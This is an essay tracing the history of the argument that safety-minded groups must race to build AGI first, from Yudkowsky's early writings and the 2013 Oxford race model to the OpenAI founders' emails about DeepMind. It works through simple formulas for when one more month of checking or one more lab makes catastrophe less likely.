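Yudkowsky wrote the essay from memory six years later, to teach readers a lesson, and the change was probably less sudden than it sounds. His doubts about "AI abuse" date from August 1999. In a mailing-list post, Yudkowsky (2004) had already admitted he was wrong about the "inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences. He thought he would have made the mistake even if nobody on the Extropians list had bugged him about it, and suspected that earlier influences, including his parents, had contributed more to it.

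### One more month of checking

If a hurried AI project would probably be fatal, somebody also has to stop the other hurried projects. Yudkowsky compared ways to stop them in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter he drafted in 2006 for a book on global catastrophes. The draft opens by warning that the greatest danger of AI is that people conclude too early that they understand it.

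Yudkowsky distinguished local strategies, which need one group with enough talent and money to do a particular job, from majoritarian strategies, which need most of a large population to go along, such as a country's voters or the world's governments. He thought local strategies were usually more plausible. He argued that building a political movement takes a lifetime of work and a lot of luck, and that the odds look better than they are because history books leave out the many movements that failed. He thought raising a hundred million dollars would be hard, but much easier than changing the politics of the whole world.

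The institute took the same view in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, where Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) argued that a restrictive treaty would be hard to enforce because of AI's benefits and the advantage it gives competitors. Their main approach was therefore to promote Friendly AI, meaning AI with benevolent motives that stay stable as it improves itself. They also wanted to avoid an arms race, because the winner might be whoever was most willing to trade safety for speed. These aims conflict, because a group that means to protect everyone by building the first superintelligence must check its work and still finish before its least careful competitor.

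The dilemma can be put in symbols. Let *p* and *q* again be the chances of catastrophe from the rival's system and the careful group's. Suppose that another month of checking would lower *q* by *c*, and that the rival has a chance *r* of finishing during that month. Launching now carries a risk of *q*. Waiting carries a risk of *r* × *p* + (1 − *r*) × (*q* − *c*), so waiting is safer when

(1 − *r*) × *c* > *r* × (*p* − *q*).

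Suppose *p* is 90%, *q* is 50% and the rival has a 2% chance of finishing this month. Another month of checking is worth it if it lowers *q* by at least 0.8 of a percentage point. If the rival's chance of finishing is 10%, the checking has to lower *q* by about 4.4 points. But if the careful group's system is just as deadly as the rival's, *p* − *q* is zero, and any checking that lowers *q* is worth doing, even if the rival is a day from finishing.

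The readers who argued under Yudkowsky's 2008 essay disagreed about these quantities, though none of them put it this way. Yvain thought that anything Yudkowsky could code right away was more likely to be friendly than the work of someone who had never considered friendliness, which makes *p* − *q* positive. The sensible course was then to do research until the last moment he could still win. Going on longer would require a lot of contempt for his competitors.

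In reply to a similar argument, Vladimir Nesov said that there is no point in reaching a bad outcome sooner. He argued that safety was a very small target and that narrowly missing it still meant failure, so a slightly more careful project gained almost nothing. He made an exception for cases where doom was otherwise 99.9% certain, when a plan with a known 1% chance of success should go ahead.

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, thought Yudkowsky's small group was unlikely to build AGI first, because it was trying to solve a harder version of the problem than anyone else with fewer of the available methods. He therefore thought its work was unlikely to matter. Legg wrote that if somebody else launches the first AGI, it kills you just the same, however committed you are to the theory of Friendly AI. He wanted to make the first powerful AGI as safe as possible, whoever built it, and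 doubted that anyone could solve friendliness without a concrete design to work from.

Yudkowsky advised researchers to ignore their rivals and the time pressure, because otherwise they could not see what the problem required. That advice is about concentration, and it doesn't answer Legg, because ignoring rivals doesn't stop them from finishing.

Carl Shulman commented that cutting precautions to beat someone more reckless is not always a mistake, but that the reasoning goes wrong when people apply it in a biased way. The formula left room for such bias because nobody had measured *p*, *q*, *r* or *c*. Someone who wanted to launch could always justify it by judging the rival a little more harshly.

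Nesov pointed out that the careful group didn't have to win. If its members convinced the leading team of the danger and were allowed to work on friendliness, that team's project would become the safe one. But the method would have to exist by then, and the leaders would have to be willing to wait for it.

### Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

Ben Goertzel was building an AGI while advising the Singularity Institute. After he blogged about his project in 2010, people influenced by the institute left hostile comments, and others emailed to ask what he thought of its position. Goertzel (2010) answered in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*. The Scary Idea was that if he or anyone else built an advanced AGI without a provably friendly design, they would very likely end the human race.

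He could find no complete argument for this, so he put one together himself in an essay that the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) reposted. In his reconstruction, a mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to humans. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values might soon change into one with no respect for them. And once an AGI reached a certain level, it would be fairly likely to improve itself so quickly that humans had little hope of stopping it.

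Goertzel agreed that the conclusion followed from the premises but wrote that he did not accept them, in a passage quoted in the LessWrong thread *Ben Goertzel: The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea* (2010). He argued that showing that something scary is possible is very different from showing that it is likely. He also complained that nobody had clarified what "provably" meant, since a mathematical proof applies to the real world only under certain assumptions, and somebody has to judge whether those are reasonable. He accepted that advanced AGI carried significant risks.

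Defenders of the institute answered that he had misunderstood where the difficulty with values lay. They mainly feared that programmers would never get human values into the machine, because programmers underestimate how complicated those values are and settle for crude substitutes. They also denied that they were singling out one unlikely disaster. They said it would be surprising if a superintelligence happened to share our particular values, and the Scary Idea was only that it probably wouldn't. A critic replied, reasonably, that there are many possible outcomes between an AI that fails to serve our values perfectly and one that kills everybody.

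Another reader noticed that the institute seemed to have had two scary ideas. The first was that it had to build AI before anyone else because it could not trust anyone else, and the second was that it could not trust itself either. More thought about friendliness made a safe AI more likely, but it also made the institute's AI less likely to be the one that determined the outcome, and nobody had a good estimate of either effect. A defender answered that an unwanted superintelligence has the same consequences whoever builds it, which is the case where *p* equals *q*.

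*What I would like the SIAI to publish*, a forum post from that November, asked the institute to state its probabilities and show how it had arrived at them. The request was fair, since the institute's 2010 paper explains why a runaway improvement in AI might be sudden and says its speed is hard to estimate, but gives no probability of catastrophe.

Goertzel's objection also gives less reason to fear rivals, though neither side made much of this. If an AGI built without a proof of safety would probably turn out all right, a competitor's probably would too, and there is less reason to rush to beat it. If such an AGI would probably be fatal, rushing to build one first would probably be fatal too. To justify a race on safety grounds, a builder has to believe that the rival's shortcuts would kill everyone and that their own probably wouldn't.

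The two camps kept talking to each other. In January 2012, the institute's executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, interviewed Goertzel. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel 2012) begins with what the two agreed on, including that humans were on a risky course in general. The institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), still had no design that it considered safe to build.

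## Models of a race and whether joining one makes the outcome safer

A builder who is afraid of losing the race may become less careful. The people arguing on the mailing lists and blogs mostly treated a builder's carefulness as fixed, but *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, modelled how much it could fall. Carl Shulman had earlier warned about biased reasoning in a comment on Yudkowsky's 2008 essay.

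### How the 2013 model works

In one model, several teams compete to build the first AI. Each has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The other teams' precautions don't affect these probabilities, because those teams never finish.

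A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival builds a safe AI, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e*, its enmity, is how much it minds a rival's safe success. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe AI is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues left out enmities above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's safe AI.

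The easiest case to follow is the one where every team can see every other team's capability. Call the leader's advantage over the runner-up *L*, and suppose the leader chooses safety *s*. To overtake, the runner-up must make up the gap by cutting its own safety below *s* − *L*, so its chance of success is below *s* − *L* too. If it holds back, the leader succeeds with probability *s*, which is worth *s* × (1 − *e*) to the runner-up. Overtaking is therefore not worth it as long as

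*s* − *L* ≤ *s* × (1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ *L* / *e*.

The leader takes as many precautions as it can without tempting the runner-up to overtake, so its safety is its lead divided by the level of enmity (*L* / *e*), up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. With the same technology and lead but half the enmity, safety rises to 0.4 and the chance of disaster falls to 60%.

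### Thinking worse of a rival

In this case, the second team's enmity, rather than the leader's own, pushes the leader to be careless, because the *e* in the calculation is how much the second team minds the first team winning. The model gives every team the same enmity, which makes this hard to see.

A team's own enmity directly affects its choice of safety when nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Cutting safety gives a team a better chance of winning but a greater risk of disaster if it does win. Winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth *s* × *e* to the team, where *s* is the safety level of both teams and *e* is the team's enmity. The more it minds losing, the more safety it will give up. With two teams, and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, each chooses a safety level of 0.5 when enmity is 1, and complete safety when enmity is 0.5.

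Enmity measures how much a team minds a rival succeeding safely, but the researchers in this history mostly say they fear a rival succeeding unsafely. A small extension of the model covers that fear. If a team's own safety is *s*, its enmity is *e*, and it believes its rival's safety is *t*, winning is worth *s* − *t* × (1 − *e*) more to it than losing. For a team with a safety of 0.8 and no enmity, winning is worth 0.2 more than losing if it thinks the rival's safety is 0.6. If it thinks the rival's safety is only 0.2, the difference is 0.6, so it has three times as much reason to drop a precaution that slows it down. A team can therefore cut its own safety because it sincerely believes the other team doesn't care about safety.

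Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies their model to an agreement to share enormous profits, which would make losing less painful. If no team minded a rival's safe success, all would take full precautions. A lab that says it is racing only for safety should therefore be content to see a rival safely finish first.

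### Why knowing more can be dangerous

Surprisingly, teams in the paper's model can become more dangerous as they learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. The table gives the chance of disaster, calculated from the paper's formulas. Capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and µ, so a larger µ makes skill matter more relative to skipping precautions.

| Teams | µ | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
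|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team that doesn't know how capable it is takes moderate precautions. Once it learns that it is weak, it has to take large risks to have much chance of winning. If teams know only their own capability, the winner is reckless only when every team is weak, which becomes rare as µ grows. If teams also know each other's capabilities, the danger comes from close races, because a team that is barely ahead can take almost no precautions without losing its lead. Close races are more common than races in which every team is weak. In the second row, where enmity is low and skipping precautions helps a lot, teams that know their rivals' capabilities may instead be safer than teams that know only their own.

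In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI developers knew almost nothing, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. Labs now test each other's released models, which puts them closer to the right-hand column of the table.

I would not take this as an argument for secrecy.

An ignorant team in the model assumes that its rivals are average, whereas the Allies, knowing almost nothing, imagined that Germany was ahead. The kind of information also matters, since knowing that a rival has stopped is generally more reassuring than knowing that it is close behind. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each permanently stop development, and examines how quickly each learns that the other has stopped. When the danger is high enough, each firm wants to stop if the other does. If each sees the other stop immediately, neither goes past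 a definite point. If they find out too slowly, both may keep racing until disaster is certain. They may also do this if each has too little trust that the other is rational, even if both are. Faster news isn't always better, because at middling levels of trust it can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

The 2013 model assumes that every team has the same enmity, that no team is mistaken about how safe its own system is, and that no government intervenes. It also assumes that each team chooses its level of safety only once. A reader in the forum discussion *AI arms race* objected that a lab might invest far more in safety once its leaders came to believe that their work was dangerous. The model therefore can't show how a real lab would behave in the last months before finishing, though it does show how teams that would all prefer to avoid a disaster can still make one likely.

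### A break-even test for one more entrant

Every team in that model is already racing. Someone deciding whether to start a lab also has to count the effect of adding a competitor. Let *d* again be the rise in the chance that a careful group finishes first, and let *p* and *q* be the chances of catastrophe from a careless winner and a careful one. Let *a* be the extra risk of catastrophe from speeding everyone up. Joining makes the outcome safer only if

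*d* × (*p* − *q*) > *a*.

Suppose a new lab raises the careful side's chance of winning by 5 percentage points, and a careful winner is 20 points less likely to cause a catastrophe than a careless one. The lab then lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.05 × 0.20, or 1 percentage point. If it also makes everyone hurry enough to add more than 1 point of risk, the world would have been safer without it.

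Five percentage points is a lot for one lab to add to the careful side's chance of finishing first. If half of its wins would otherwise have gone to an equally careful lab, it needs a 10% chance of finishing first to add that much.

The harm from speed is harder to estimate. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that a race leaves less time for alignment work, draws money and people away from safety research, and encourages secrecy. The economist Gan (2026) gives a rough idea of how much difference a month makes in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, which models labs going from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the main scenario, three racing labs take 18 months to get there, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Gan took both numbers from another group's worked example, so they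 are assumptions rather than findings.

At that pace, one more month for everyone would lower the chance of catastrophe by about 2 percentage points. The new lab's 1-point gain would disappear if its arrival sped everyone up by about two weeks. In Gan's milder scenario, where the racing labs have a 25% chance of catastrophe, a speedup of a little over three weeks would cancel the gain.

These figures depend on safety researchers learning something useful in the extra month. If they learn nothing, delay in Gan's main scenario only prolongs the exposure to danger, and speeding up would do no harm. *Against racing to AGI* describes a similar argument from supporters of racing, that alignment researchers need powerful models to study, and later to help with the research, so slowing model development would also slow alignment. The break-even test may depend more on how far this is true than on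 which lab is most responsible.

Gan also varied the number of labs. The chance of catastrophe was 53% with two labs, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. In these runs the rise comes entirely from labs going faster, because Gan holds the industry's total danger constant at any given speed. Suppose a careful third lab joins two careless ones and has a one-in-three chance of winning. To offset the 22 points added by going from two labs to three, its chance of causing a catastrophe if it won would have to be more than 66 points lower than a careless winner's. If a careless winner had a 75% chance, the careful lab's would have to be below 9%. This calculation favors the newcomer, since any lab in Gan's model can cause the catastrophe, whether or not it wins.

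An individual who joins an existing lab changes both sides of the test by much less, but the ratio between them still matters. If the careful lab has a safety advantage of 20 points, joining passes the test only if it adds less than a fifth of a point of risk for each point it adds to that lab's chance of winning. Someone who works only on alignment may pass easily, while a colleague who makes training faster may fail.

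### If the winner loses too

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum assign scores to the outcomes in the argument for racing. If both sides hold back, each gets 3. If one races alone, it gets 4 and the other gets 0, and if both race, each gets 2. To account for the dangers of racing and their doubts about the prize, they lower the score for racing alone to 3 and the score when both race to 1. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, which is true only if "dominant" means better whatever the rival does. With the new scores, racing and holding back are equally good if the rival holds back, but racing is still better if the rival races, by 1 to 0. They decline to say what a country should do if its rival is certain to race, because they don't think any rival is.

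Many people in AI labs think they would be more careful than their rivals, which can seem like a reason to race. Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers, argued against this reasoning in Time in 2023. In an ordinary arms race one side can get ahead and win, but in this one the winner may be the AI itself, so rushing can be the losing move. She compares the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by stepping carefully, but one person thinks, "I bet I can sprint more carefully than Bob".

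Grace lists several things that would change the right choice, including how much danger a second racer adds and how bad it is to come second. Suppose that a rival racing alone has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that with two racers the chance is 70%, with each equally likely to win. If your enmity is 0.3, a rival's safe success is worth 0.7 to you, compared with 1 for your own. Holding back is then worth 0.5 × 0.7, or 0.35, and racing is worth 0.3 × 0.85, or about 0.26. Holding back is therefore better, even though the rival won't. If your enmity is 0.8, holding back is worth 0.10 and racing 0.18, so racing is better. Two people who agree about every technical risk can therefore still disagree about whether to race, because one of them minds a rival's success much more.

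Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the race on technical grounds. In *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that current methods don't produce AIs that do what their makers intend, and that solving this would normally take a lot of trial and error, which is too dangerous here. The operators at Chernobyl had a reactor that physicists understood and a safety manual, though they ignored it. AI engineers have neither, and Yudkowsky and Soares argue that good intentions won't help them, because an AI doesn't simply take on the preferences of whoever builds it.

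In the break-even test, *p* then equals *q* and joining gains nothing. The argument also works in a weaker form, where care helps only slightly. If a careless lab had a 99% chance of causing a catastrophe and a careful one 97%, a 5-point rise in the careful side's chance of winning would lower the risk of catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point. But the argument still requires care to make very little difference, and someone who thinks today's alignment methods work fairly well has no reason to accept that.

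### What a careful leader can do with a lead

Defenders of joining the race answer that a careful lab in front can spend its lead on safety and set norms that others follow, as Amodei argues for Anthropic. The 2013 model supports the claim about spending a lead on safety. In that model, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity between the teams, so a larger lead allows more safety.

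Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model how such a race unfolds over time. Safety knowledge improves at a steady rate, and disaster becomes possible once the most advanced AI gets ahead of it. In one equilibrium, the leader races to a chosen distance beyond the safe level, then pauses until either safety or its rival catches up. It does this only to protect its profits. Firms only race when the danger is low, and they pause when it is high. In between, either pattern can be an equilibrium, so what each firm does depends on what it expects of the other. Even a leader that pauses may stop at an unsafe level, and its existing systems remain dangerous while it waits. Pausing is also harder to sustain when firms can hide their strongest models for a while, as AI companies do.

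A careful lab can also do harm by coming second. Suppose the leader in the 2013 model is 0.5 ahead at full enmity, so its safety is 0.5. A new lab then arrives 0.1 behind it. To stay ahead, the leader has to cut its safety to 0.1, which raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 90%. If the new lab were content for the leader to win safely, it would have no reason to overtake, and the leader could keep its safety at 0.5 as long as it believed this.

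There is a little experimental evidence on whether one developer's caution makes others more cautious. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the choices of 338 people playing a race game in pairs. In each round a player chose safe development, which moved them one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. Unsafe choices also raised the player's risk of a setback if they won or tied, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

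The researchers had predicted that players facing a 90% maximum would be more careful than those facing 60%, but they weren't. Players' general appetite for risk didn't predict their choices either, but their opponent's last move did. Players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, and more likely to switch to safe development after their opponent had played safe. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks, but this result is less certain because it was statistically significant in only one of the two versions of the full analysis.

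This gives some support to Amodei's hope that good behaviour spreads, and suggests that bad behaviour spreads in the same way. Both findings come from unplanned analyses. Also, the setback affected only the player who took the risk, so players didn't have to fear that a careless opponent would ruin everyone.

### When a rule would help

Evolutionary models treat a race as a population of developers in which the more successful strategies spread. In *To regulate or not* (2019), safe developers pay for precautions and move more slowly, while unsafe ones move faster but risk suffering a setback themselves. Fernández Domingos and Han built a similar model of their experiment. When the maximum risk was 10%, always being unsafe did best. At 60%, the best strategy was to start unsafe and then respond to the opponent's last move, and at 90% it was to start safe and then do the same. If the model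 is right, a fine or legal liability for cutting corners has to be large to change how developers start, and a moderate one may still leave those who start unsafe with an advantage. However, the people in the experiment behaved much the same at 60% and 90%.

These models understate the problem if a disaster would hit everyone. In Gan's model, each of three labs counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, but keeps the whole benefit of arriving early. A rule setting the same research speed for all three would extend the 18 months to 69 and cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 6%. If one lab slowed to that speed by itself, its rivals would slow down only part of the way, and the chance would fall to 57%. Gan stresses that this is just 27% of what the common rule achieves, but a reduction of 18 percentage points is hard to reconcile with the belief that one lab's restraint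 changes nothing.

### How talk of a race can start one

When firms might race or pause depending on what they expect of each other, a speech about winning can affect which they do. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) warned about this in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, when the language was still fairly new. They distinguished the risks of a race from the risks of describing AI development as one, and looked for other descriptions that would encourage developers to work together. In the terms of the 2013 model, race talk can raise enmity by making a rival's success count as a defeat. It also gives the rival a reason to think holding back would be foolish.

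Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026) describes how this may have happened between the United States and China. American companies cited Chinese competition when they asked for military contracts or lighter regulation. China's main AI plan is about using AI throughout the economy and doesn't mention AGI. China's latest five-year plan says only that the country will explore ways of developing general AI. Several Chinese companies say they want to build AGI, but they have far less money to spend on it than their American competitors.

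The best evidence that talking about a race did harm in itself is an anecdote. In summer 2025 the White House published an AI plan that began by declaring a race for global dominance. Samm Sacks, an American researcher, was then at a conference in Shanghai, where a Chinese participant said the plan made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. Nobody has measured how much such talk changed either government's actions. The article reporting the remark draws on research co-written by Ó hÉigeartaigh, so it is not independent support for the 2018 warning. It also notes that the two governments were considering official talks on AI, so talk of a race had not ruled out cooperation.

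Transformer also repeats a New Yorker report about Sam Altman, one of OpenAI's founders. In 2017 he told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One of the officials later concluded that the story was just a sales pitch.

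## Companies founded to keep a rival from getting there first, 2014 to 2024

Sam Altman used the race argument in private two years before he told American intelligence officials about a Chinese AGI project. On 25 May 2015 he emailed Elon Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and the researchers would earn startup-style pay if it worked. Musk replied two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation", and they announced OpenAI that December.

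The email became public because Musk later sued OpenAI, and Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces it from the court record. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects much more of the founders' correspondence, from 2015 to 2022. Hayden Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*, in The Verge, lists the exhibits from the 2026 trial. These records are unusually good evidence because most of the writers weren't writing for the public. But the two sides in the lawsuit chose much of what was released, and the founders discussed a lot by phone. Altman was also writing to a possible donor, so the first email is partly a pitch.

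### Why Google worried them

In 2014, Google bought DeepMind, a London company trying to build AGI. Demis Hassabis ran it, and his co-founders included Shane Legg, who had argued with Yudkowsky in 2008. Musk testified in 2026 that Google had all the money, computers and talent in AI at the time. "There was no counterbalance," he said, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

Altman's first email contains only part of the race argument. He wrote that AI was coming and nobody could stop it, and he assumed it mattered who got there first. He didn't explain why Google would be worse than anyone else, or ask whether another well-funded lab would make everyone hurry. A month later he added that the new lab should use the first general AI for "individual empowerment", because spreading power widely seemed safest, and that safety should be "a first-class requirement".

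Musk's objection to DeepMind was also largely about power. In November 2015 he suggested calling the new lab Freemind, as the opposite of DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". He wrote that "action should follow belief" if he really believed that AI might be the biggest near-term threat to human existence.

The following February, Greg Brockman, another founder, asked Musk how much to offer recruits. Musk told him in an email to do whatever it took, because otherwise "we will get whipped by Deepmind". He added that "Deepmind is causing me extreme mental stress" and that it would be really bad news if DeepMind won, given its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". The email shows that his fear of a rival directly influenced how much he was willing to spend on recruits.

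The fear that DeepMind will rule the world counts as enmity in the 2013 Oxford model, because someone who holds it has reason to object to a DeepMind AI even if that AI is perfectly safe.

The released emails contain very little evidence that DeepMind was careless. In January 2016 Hassabis, whom OpenAI's founders feared, warned Musk that their plan to open-source AI would not "magically solve the safety problem" and might make the world less safe. Earlier releases of the email hide the sender's name, but a trial exhibit identifies him. Readers of the email archive wondered why the founders had singled him out. One pointed out that he is a champion player of Diplomacy, a board game that people win by betraying their allies at the right moment, but that is little reason to fear him.

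### What the fear was used to justify

On 8 December 2015 Musk and Altman were drafting an announcement that described OpenAI's pay as "low compared to what others will offer". Three days later Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to the whole team, and asked Musk whether he could raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. The day after the launch, OpenAI raised the founding team's salaries from $175,000 to $275,000 and asked each person to promise to ignore other offers. Some of them could still have earned far more elsewhere, including one to whom Facebook had verbally offered about $1.25 million a year.

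Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million for OpenAI, but Musk wanted to announce $1 billion so that they wouldn't sound hopeless next to Google and Facebook. The nonprofit eventually received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, according to *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (OpenAI, 2024).

Musk also wanted speed. In February 2016 he thought DeepMind's chance of creating a "deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two or three years, and added that it was "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". Arthur Compton had made the same choice about Germany in 1942. If the answer to a strong rival is to go faster, this seemingly prudent choice leads people to go faster than the facts justify.

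By July 2017 Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, was convinced that computing power would decide who built AGI. He estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's AI groups, had about 100,000 graphics processors. OpenAI had 600, and he wanted 5,000 as soon as possible. He thought that in as little as four years an overnight experiment with the right algorithm might produce AGI, and he wanted OpenAI to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage". He also expected robotics to be completely solved by 2020, which did not happen.

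Gregory recounts in *How Fear Fueled the Race to Build Artificial Intelligence* that less than a week later, Musk urged a meeting of American governors to regulate AI while they still could. Someone who accepts the race argument can consistently ask for rules and still hurry in case they never come. But in June 2015 Altman had suggested holding back a letter on regulation until the lab was under way, and Musk had agreed. They committed to racing before making much effort to find out whether governments could stop anyone.

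The same fear helped turn OpenAI from a nonprofit into a company. In December 2016 Musk told colleagues at another of his companies that OpenAI was not on a path to catch up with DeepMind. He thought the nonprofit structure might have been a mistake, because "sense of urgency is not as high". On 13 July 2017 he and Brockman agreed that a nonprofit might no longer be the right structure. Eight days later Musk forwarded a news story about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, adding that the Chinese would do whatever it took to obtain what OpenAI developed. He called this "maybe another reason to change course". Brockman replied that he agreed completely and sketched a path from nonprofit to for-profit company to "government project". OpenAI (2024) published this exchange in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, while it was fighting Musk's lawsuit.

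In 2019, OpenAI created a for-profit company that capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in. When Musk complained the next year about OpenAI's ties to Microsoft, Altman texted him that OpenAI could not "hold a candle to DeepMind" without many billions of dollars, and that Microsoft seemed the best way to get them.

OpenAI's founders also planned to share less. After Hassabis's warning, Sutskever told his colleagues that if unsafe AI was easier to build than safe AI, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware. He said OpenAI should therefore become less open as it got closer to AGI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied, "Yup". That is a real safety reason for secrecy, though Sutskever wanted to keep publishing for the time being because it helped with recruitment.

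Two years later Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI to work for Musk at Tesla, gave a competitive reason. He thought that a lab that published its research but couldn't seriously compete with Google might be helping Google "for free". OpenAI's founders had set out to counter Google, but their lab's research had already helped it. In July 2017 Sutskever reported that Google's DeepMind had used one of OpenAI's algorithms to teach simulated bodies parkour.

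### The fear turns on Musk

Musk and the other founders argued about the new company through September 2017. Musk wanted more than half of the shares, initial control and the job of chief executive. On 20 September Sutskever wrote to him and Altman on behalf of himself and Brockman. They told Musk that his terms gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They said they shared his fear that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship", so it would be a bad idea to create a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose to.

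The founders had agreed that they could not trust Hassabis with AGI, but they couldn't agree on which of them to trust instead. Sutskever and Brockman also had doubts about Altman, and asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" Den Otter had raised the same problem on the Extropians list in 1999.

Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough and would not fund OpenAI until the others firmly committed to staying. The letter from Sutskever and Brockman is the best evidence that some founders sincerely feared a dictatorship, since the two badly wanted to keep Musk and knew that sending it might drive him away.

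They also admitted that they had let the prospect of money in two or three years drive their decisions, and that this was why they had not objected to Musk's control earlier. Atkins (2026), in *What Will Take Me To $1B?*, reports evidence from the trial that Brockman wrote the title question in his journal days after telling Musk that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit. A person can both fear a dictatorship and want a billion dollars, and these documents don't show which mattered more.

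In January 2018 Musk wrote that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". He thought the only ways forward were a major expansion of OpenAI or of Tesla's AI work. Brockman argued against racing in his reply, writing, "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." He said OpenAI was not willing to "destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race", and called the moral high ground its biggest tool. In the same email he proposed growing OpenAI from about 100 staff at the end of 2018 to 900 two years later.

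Musk left the board in February, intending to compete with Google through Tesla. That month his adviser Shivon Zilis urged him to find a way to slow Hassabis down, which she called "the only nonnegotiable net good action" she could see. Musk doubted that he could do so meaningfully.

### The promise to stop competing

In April 2018 OpenAI published a charter, which is preserved in ETO AGORA, a collection of AI policy documents. The company said it was concerned that the last stage of AGI development might become a race without time for adequate precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would therefore "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be the project having a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

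A lab that sincerely made this promise would not be hostile to a careful rival. OpenAI was behind Google at the time, so the promise could have done some good, because a leader that isn't afraid of being overtaken can take more precautions. But that would have worked only if Google believed the promise. The draft that Altman showed Musk named nobody outside OpenAI to decide whether a rival counted as value-aligned, and the founders had spent years describing the leading lab as a possible dictatorship. OpenAI would also have needed to know how close the rival was. In the same draft, the company committed to staying at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, on the grounds that advocacy alone would not be enough.

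The promise had some substance, at least at first. In its draft announcement of the for-profit company in 2019, OpenAI said it would be willing to merge with a value-aligned organisation to avoid a race, even if investors received nothing.

*Our principles* (Altman, 2026) set out a new list of commitments for OpenAI in April 2026. According to Index.vn, the list leaves out the promise to step aside. Euronews (2026) reports that OpenAI instead expects to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further. Acting on this might do more good than the old promise, because several developers could wait together. But unlike the old promise, the new one doesn't state what would trigger it, at least in the passage Euronews quotes.

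By then, one of the leading companies was a rival that former OpenAI staff had founded in the name of safety, and it could have asked OpenAI to honour the 2018 promise. There is no evidence that this is why OpenAI left the promise out.

### Anthropic and xAI

Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Elon Musk says they left because they had lost trust in Sam Altman's leadership, according to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026). Musk wasn't at OpenAI at the time and has his own quarrel with Altman, so his account is weak evidence of the founders' motives.

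Amodei says the case for Anthropic is a "Race to the Top", in which competitors copy a safety-minded lab at the frontier, and he denies that the aim was to finish a safe AI first. In practice the two aims require much the same pace, because competitors have little reason to copy a lab that has fallen far behind. No comparable set of private emails shows how Anthropic's founders argued among themselves in 2021, so it would be unfair to conclude that their motives were better or worse than those of OpenAI's founders.

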